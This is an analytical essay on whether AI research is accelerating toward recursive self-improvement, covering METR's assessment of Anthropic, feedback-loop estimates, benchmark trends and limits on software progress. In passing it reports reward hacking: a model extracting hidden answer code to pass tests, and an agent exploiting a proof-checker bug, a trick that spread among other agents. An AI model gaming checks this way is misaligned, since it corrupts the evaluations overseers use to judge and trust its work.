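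METR also included models the public hasn't seen, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress could explain the data from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

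METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. AI couldn't yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

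METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, if the index gives too much weight to tasks with checkable answers, or if factors other than AI mattered more than METR thought. It may be too low if further automation is already adding to the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

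### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redactions especially weaken the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI aren't public.

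Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and could help others go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

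There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic gave it free use of its models but didn't pay it, and according to Mowshowitz the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

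### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (as reported by Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured all of the improvement in its models.

The private version of the risk report, which METR read, gave an estimate closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version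 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two organisations also used different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while Anthropic, in its August statement, compared its present pace with what it would be without AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. In that case, AI has made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast.

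AI's effect could also be larger than the overall speedup. If improvements have become harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to 0.9 times the old pace. AI would then have made progress 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's safety policy uses another definition, described in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automation rather than more compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

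Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's estimate doesn't quite establish it. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, while METR used the rate over about a year and a half. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure would be only a 1.7-fold increase under the policy. The policy also covers overall progress, not just progress on well-specified tasks. But it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the condition before its test scores show a doubling.

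In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates their speedup in three steps.

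Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and software. Training compute hasn't been growing any faster, so faster software progress must account for all of the acceleration. If software provided a share s of the earlier growth, software progress must become 1 + 1/s times as fast for total progress to become twice as fast. That is 3 times as fast if software provided half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 times if it provided two-thirds. This fits Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

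She then assumes that research labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast with the same experimental compute therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic has been working at the new pace for months, so AI must now help more than it did at the start to maintain that pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI has multiplied research labour by roughly ten, although she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

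Cotra means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain staff reported. But the agreement gives her estimate little support because the staff polls were so informal.

Her answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the required increase at that point would be about three- to fivefold. If compute were much harder to replace, no increase in labour would be enough. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, research input could at most double, so software progress couldn't become three times as fast unless researchers benefited more than proportionately from each other's work.

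METR's findings are therefore some evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. But Anthropic may have had more compute for experiments, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

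### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a doubling of the pace of software progress doesn't show that the loop could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic was still using more training compute each year. When the stock of chips is growing, a loop gain of only 0.5 is enough to double the long-run pace.

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation aren't yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. In a rough calculation first issued in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues likewise find that the feedback loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

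In the simplest version of their approach, the loop gain is e × r, where e is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in software strengthens the research workforce. If e is 0.3 and r is 1.5, the loop gain is 0.45. If AI then takes over more of the research and e rises above 0.67, the loop gain passes 1 with r unchanged.

The main objection is that neither r nor e is well known. Once we allow for the growth of compute, r could be 0.6, and the loop gain would then be only 0.6 even under full automation, when e reaches 1. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r would require data on how companies divide their research spending among paying people, running experiments and running AI researchers.

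Naam puts the loop much further from the threshold. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that it would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2. He expects very rapid progress and thinks autonomous self-improvement will eventually arrive, but he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He bases his case on diminishing returns and on the gap between test results and real research at OpenAI. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

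METR's figures allow a rough check on this estimate. If Naam is right that the loop is below the threshold, and if its effects have had time to build up, feedback makes progress 1/(1 − g) times as fast as it would otherwise be, where g is the loop gain. The table applies this formula to METR's low, central and high estimates of Anthropic's pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each case.

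| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI | Loop gain | Strengthening needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Naam's estimate is consistent with the low end of METR's range. By METR's central estimate, the loop would need to become only two and a half times stronger.

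The calculation is crude. It assumes that the loop hasn't crossed the threshold, so it can't be used to test whether it has. It also treats all of AI's help as feedback from better software, but some of that help came from running more or larger models on new chips, so the true loop gain could be lower. The gain could also be higher, because METR measured total progress, and software progress must have sped up by more.

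Another weakness of Naam's evidence from OpenAI is that it measures what AI can do without human help. At Anthropic, AI seems to have sped up research mainly by assisting people. A model that fails a third of its tasks when working alone can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher spots the failures quickly. So AI could be speeding up research a lot today even if it can work alone only for short stretches, but people's time would limit the speed-up.

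Some observers take Anthropic's automation figures as a sign that this limit won't last. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. Companies have good reason to hand over the easiest work first, so the automated share could rise quickly for a while and then more slowly, leaving people with the tasks that matter most to the pace of research.

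## Whether trend data can tell an S-curve from an exponential

Todd's extrapolation, like most forecasts of AI progress, assumes that a recent trend will keep its shape. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The table compares a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, with an exponential that starts on the same path. When the logistic curve is at a fraction q of the ceiling, the exponential is at q/(1 − q) times the ceiling. The last column assumes that capability initially doubled every four months.

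| Logistic curve | Exponential at the same moment | Logistic growth rate compared with its start | Logistic doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 1.01% | 99% | 4.04 months |
| 10% | 11.1% | 90% | 4.4 months |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 900% | 10% | 40 months |

When the logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% above it. The logistic curve then takes about 13 months to reach half the ceiling, and another 13 to reach 90%. A forecaster could see nearly exponential growth for years and then get about a year's warning that it was ending.

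Measurement error can easily hide the early part of the slowdown. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. A 10% drop in the growth rate would lengthen the doubling time to 146 days, well within that interval. A 50% drop would lengthen it to 262 days, but even that would become clear only after several new models had followed the slower trend.

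Early data are even less useful for estimating the height of the ceiling. When a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, making the ceiling ten times higher changes the curve's current level by less than 1%.

### One record on three scales

Like the tests of self-improving agents, any benchmark scored from 0 to 100% must level off near the top, even if ability keeps improving. Researchers call this saturation.

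When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers usually write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no long trend to extrapolate. In 2013, someone could have used past scores to predict how well computers would recognise speech in 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

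METR avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. The table uses METR's estimates for four models, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). For the last column, I assume that a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks |
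|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 5.5 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.5 | 92% |

Progress looks explosive when measured in hours, with three-quarters of the total gain coming in the last six months. It is closer to a straight line when measured in doublings, though the line steepens somewhat as the doubling time falls from about six months to three. Progress on one-hour tasks seems to be slowing, because the score rose by 35 points in the eight months before GPT-5 and only 17 in the six months after.

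All three columns describe the same models, so we can't tell from a bend in just one of them whether AI is approaching a limit. For recursive self-improvement, the most useful measure would be how much each model speeds up AI research, but there is no long data series for that.

### METR's time horizons

METR's current series, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had to use an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each AI several times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

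log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, a measures the AI's ability, and b determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

METR first reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted that data with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a logistic curve that had reached only 10% of its ceiling would also look almost perfectly exponential. In Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year measured from 2019, about 7-fold from 2023 and about 17-fold from 2024.

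The newest models are also the hardest to measure. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers estimates in this range unreliable. Although its scale has no upper limit, its set of tasks is limited, so a model that solves nearly all of them gets a very uncertain horizon.

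Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. If time horizons double every four months, that difference is about a year and a half of progress.

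Even with perfect measurements, multiplying task length by the same factor might not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log₂ t with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

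GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes, so most of the progress between them was across this easier stretch. If the curve is right, growth in ability has sped up since o1 by more than the doubling times suggest. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer scores them, none involves other agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in few of them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. These objections affect the level of the trend more than its growth rate. If horizons on real work were always a tenth as long as METR's, they would still double just as often. The growth rate would be misleading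 only if that ratio were changing.

Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, shows faster progress at lower success rates. From March to October, the estimated success rate of its agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Assuming the mix of tasks hadn't become easier, the length of task they could complete about 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

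Both findings can be true. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If a third of all tasks, long and short, were impossible for agents, their overall success rate could never reach 80%, however quickly they improved at the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical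 arguments.

Performance on tasks with checkable answers shows no clear sign of a plateau, but there is hardly any trend in research judgement to extrapolate yet.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On this curve, growth in the time horizon, measured in hours gained per month, peaked on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

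This comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale. A 50% error is two minutes for GPT-4 and 90 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 2,000 times as much, so the logistic curve mainly had to fit the newest models. METR instead fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

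Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's steepest point with a horizon of about three hours, so the fitted ceiling was probably no higher than about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then reached an estimated 12 hours and at least 16. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, but together the two results make a six-hour ceiling hard to defend, though they don't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues say that the data can't exclude either kind of growth, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

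### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index isn't tied to an outside measure such as human working time, which lets it include more kinds of tests but makes the score harder to interpret.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's later data, up to September 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the rate of improvement increased once and has been roughly steady since.

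A straight line on this index means exponential growth in a model's odds of success on a given test, because each additional point on this type of scale multiplies those odds by the same factor. But a loop above the threshold should make the line keep getting steeper, and so far its slope has changed only once. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, appeared around then and could explain the change without any feedback from AI research.

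This does not necessarily conflict with METR's finding that scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, because the two trends cover different groups of models. If a company starts behind its rivals and then speeds up, its own trend gets steeper before the trend for the best model from any company does. METR's trend also includes unreleased models. If the acceleration is real and continues, it should eventually appear in the wider index.

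### Growth from larger budgets

Exponentially growing budgets can produce an exponential trend without a feedback loop. Suppose the time horizon doubles whenever training compute quadruples, and companies quadruple their compute every year. The horizon then doubles every year. If investors stop paying for more chips, the horizon stops growing, even if AI is nowhere near a limit on what software can do.

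*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%. If software kept improving at the same pace on a fixed stock of chips, the horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131, with a range of about 185 to 420 days. Even these doubling times may be too short, since growing compute probably helped researchers find the better algorithms. People also found most of those algorithms, so AI improving AI software accounts for an even smaller part of the trend.

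Companies can also speed up a trend temporarily by moving compute to a new use. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of spending on compute. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its compute to 50%, it gets a 50-fold increase without buying more chips, but it can then at most double that share. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

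Researchers looking for evidence of feedback have to look for growth that speeds up when growth in these inputs doesn't. METR did this at Anthropic when it ruled out faster growth in training compute, but much of its evidence that AI was the main cause remains secret.

Extending such a short trend can give startling results. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. That seems right, because a year of faster growth could be either the start of a runaway feedback loop or a temporary boost from a new training method.

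### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

A technology can keep growing exponentially even though each method of improving it levels off. For example, chip manufacturers spent decades making processors faster by raising their clock speed, the number of steps they carry out each second. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. Later, they designed chips specifically for AI. Total computing power kept growing even though each approach had diminishing returns.

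Suppose each new AI training method eventually makes models ten times as capable before its gains level off, and a new method arrives every two years. Capability then grows tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months, as METR's time horizon did from 2019 to 2025. Someone studying a single method might predict a plateau, even though total capability would follow a slightly wavy exponential.

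Ge and colleagues think something like this has happened in AI. In their more detailed model, the gains from larger models and more data followed one S-curve, and training models to reason started a second, which multiplied the gains from the first. They estimate that growth from the first curve peaked in November 2024 and that growth from reasoning would peak in June 2026. METR's November results suggest that capability didn't level off soon afterwards, but this doesn't rule out their estimate, because an S-curve still rises quickly just after its steepest point.

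A fixed number of S-curves provably can't sustain an exponential. When components multiply together, their growth rates add. If five components each grow at 10% a year, the total grows at about 50% a year. When one of them levels off, the rate falls to about 40%, then to 30% when the next does, and reaches zero once all five have.

An exponential trend can last only if researchers keep finding new methods, and this may take more and more effort, as Bloom and colleagues showed for Moore's law. An automated workforce could provide that extra effort. But if most of the gains depend on rare ideas like the transformer, the trend could flatten for years while AI researchers look for the next one.

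### Thorstad's case and the history of technology

Many technologies have levelled off after a period of rapid growth. Airliners flew at around 100 miles an hour in the 1920s and almost 600 by the end of the 1950s. Had speeds kept multiplying at that rate, they would have reached 3,600 by 1990, but apart from Concorde and a Soviet rival, airliners have stayed close to 600 ever since. Speeds levelled off well below the physical limit because flying faster than sound used too much fuel to be worth it for most passengers.

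Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would avoid this pattern. Besides the lack of strong evidence and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives three more reasons. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, physical limits eventually stop growth, and large increases in inputs like computing power may bring much smaller increases in intelligence. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength.

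The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the gains are linear only on the logarithmic Elo scale. Thorstad and his opponents need to agree on a scale before the chess record can support either side, though this objection doesn't show that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

His other points don't depend on the scale. The usual reply to them is that earlier technologies didn't add to the number of researchers working on them. A faster airliner didn't provide more engineers to design the next one, whereas more efficient AI would enlarge the workforce that improves it. Past plateaus are therefore good evidence that research gets harder, but a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers grows with the technology.

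World population, which Thorstad uses as a warning, is a closer precedent because a population supplies its own researchers. For much of history, more people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This loop weakened because people in richer societies chose to have fewer children, not because ideas ran out. Better technology then no longer led to a larger population. An AI loop could break in a similar way if companies found it more profitable to use their chips to serve customers than to do research, or if governments limited how many AI researchers they could run.

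The reply also doesn't answer Thorstad's point about physical limits. Feedback can bring AI to a ceiling sooner, but it can't raise the ceiling. It also shortens the warning that trend data could give. When capability doubles every four months, a logistic curve takes about 13 months to rise from 10% of its ceiling to half. If feedback had cut the doubling time to one month by the 10% point, the same rise would take only about three months, less time than it takes to train some frontier models.

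## How far software could improve: calculated limits and expert estimates

Software running on a fixed stock of chips has to stop improving at some point, because the chips can do only so many calculations a second and every task needs some minimum number of them. Mathematicians know that minimum for a few tasks. For example, any program that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so a better method could save less than 3% of the comparisons.

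Tasks can also require a minimum amount of data. Suppose a coin lands on heads either 50% or 51% of the time. Telling which is true takes about 10,000 tosses, and no algorithm can do it reliably with ten. Even a perfect AI would face this limit whenever it had to learn from noisy experiments.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists further limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, many physical experiments have to run in real time, and there are mathematical questions that no program can answer. These limits are too remote or too general to show where AI software on today's chips would level off.

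### Why nobody can calculate the ceiling

Sorting is unusual because the minimum number of steps it requires is known. The textbook way to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and mathematicians have been finding faster methods since 1969. Any method has to use all two million numbers in the matrices, but nobody knows how close to that minimum a method can get.

Even a proven limit may matter little in practice. Playing provably perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could examine, but chess programs beat every human player with a tiny fraction of that computation by using good approximations. Genewein and colleagues point out that a useful limit on AI would require proof that a problem is hard to solve exactly and also has no good approximate solution, and that theorists can rarely prove both.

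They think the difficulty may be unavoidable, because of a result about data compression. The first million digits of pi seem to have no pattern, but a short program can print them all. No general method can find the shortest program that reproduces a piece of data, or predict how well an even shorter program could approximate it. Compressing data well is equivalent to predicting it well, so AI systems face the same problem. The only general way to find out how good a small program can be is to find it and run it.

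A long period without progress would therefore not prove that software had reached its ceiling. Researchers might simply have missed the next improvement.

### Limits on speed and limits on intelligence

If two programs give the same answer to every question but one is twice as fast, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes an extreme case, a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down.

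Hutter uses games to show how intelligence itself could have a limit. In tic-tac-toe, a player who knows the best strategy can't play any better, only faster. Chess also has a best strategy, but programs can keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it. He thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, and possibly unlimited.

Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed measuring intelligence as average performance across all tasks that a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. Scores range from 0 to 1, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, has the highest possible score. Intelligence therefore has an upper bound on this measure, but that doesn't rule out enormous improvement. A chess program whose score rises from 0.99 to 0.999 gains less than 1%, but its distance from a perfect score shrinks tenfold. Hutter finds the score itself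 a more natural scale for chess than the distance from perfection, but notes that a tiny advantage can decide a contest.

A more important question is how far human intelligence is from the maximum. Hutter doubts that it is close, though he can't rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms in ways that speed alone can't explain, and he sees no good reason why the progression should end with humans. If people were already near the maximum, they could watch a slowed-down recording of a society of very fast AIs and understand what was happening.

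Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources was implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gave no calculation to support this. His related argument, that an individual with limited computing power must have limited intelligence, shows that a ceiling exists but not that it is low. He was writing in February 2012, before most of the efficiency gains in modern AI. Those gains don't refute him, because the stock of chips was growing at the same time.

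### Whether AI would level off near human level

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Even if individual systems never got beyond human level, developers could run more of them as efficiency improved. They put gains in inference efficiency at about threefold a year for models with public weights. If that continued for five years, a company could run 243 times as many copies on the same chips.

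A larger group isn't necessarily more intelligent. In 2012, Hutter observed that ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, but he saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its quality. The 2026 paper leaves open which tasks large groups of AI systems would do better, and whether near-identical copies would benefit much from working together.

It also describes a possible limit on individual systems, which co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. The paper argues that a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI might then have to discover new concepts through physical experiments, which would slow the loop to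 the pace of those experiments.

The example is less decisive than it sounds, because no individual scientist from that period would have reached general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries. A fairer test, which nobody has done, would give a large group of AI systems the same starting knowledge and let them run experiments and build on each other's work.

Misleading scores are already a problem in small self-improvement loops. They could also stop progress far below any limit on software, especially once AI systems are better than the people who score them. In one case study in the paper, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents noticed the cheating and protested, but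 had no way to stop it.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden made the most detailed attempt to quantify the ceiling. They modelled a software-driven explosion with chips held fixed, starting when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The results depend mainly on how much this initially speeds up software progress, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches the ceiling.

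Davidson and Houlden drew on several sources to estimate the initial speed-up. A survey asked five researchers how much such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress, and their average answer was 5 times. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their average rose to 14 times. Davidson and Houlden doubled these figures to get the effect on software alone, because they assume software accounts for half of AI progress. A simple economic model gave 15 times. They chose a range of 2 to 32 and a deliberately cautious median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

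The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. Adjustments like Eth and Davidson's first raise it to about 4 and then lower it to 1.7. A final cut, to 1.2, allows for the progress software will make towards its ceiling before full automation arrives. This cut assumes the ceiling is about ten orders of magnitude away, so the estimate of r depends partly on a guess about the ceiling. The full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

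### Six to sixteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden compared AI training with human learning to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limit. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to replace researchers would take about 10^28, making it four orders of magnitude less efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

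They then asked how much more efficient than a human brain a learning system could be. The table gives their estimates.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material to learn from | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
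| Going beyond the best combinations of human genes | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low estimates gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, while the high ones give 90 trillion, or roughly 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

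The largest entry in the table depends on an analogy between brains and language models. Researchers have found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens of text per weight. The brain has about 10^14 connections, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. The rule for language models would give it two million times as much. A smaller network with more data might then learn the same things with far less computation. But the brain may not follow that rule, and one piece of data a second is only a rough guess.

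Even the low end of the range, six orders of magnitude, would exceed any historical gain Davidson and Houlden know of. It would be 45 times the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language-model training, and would come without an increase in the number of chips. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

### How much progress the model predicts

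Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges and different assumptions about how much researchers get in each other's way. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

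They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Software accounts for half of overall progress in the model, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. Thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a completely new approach to AI.

Allowing time to train each new model hardly changed the results. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32% in a version that started from today's AI and sped up gradually, but that version also assumed a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

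These probabilities summarise judgements and can't test them. For example, the model gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up because about 60% of the values drawn from Davidson and Houlden's chosen range for r are above 1. The model also assumes that researchers can partly replace experimental compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A lower elasticity could stop the acceleration long before software reached its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the specific numbers.

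### What a higher ceiling would change

An improvement of six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, and one of 16 orders is about 53. If the limit were 16 orders of magnitude rather than six, the best possible software would be ten billion times better, but reaching it might not take much longer.

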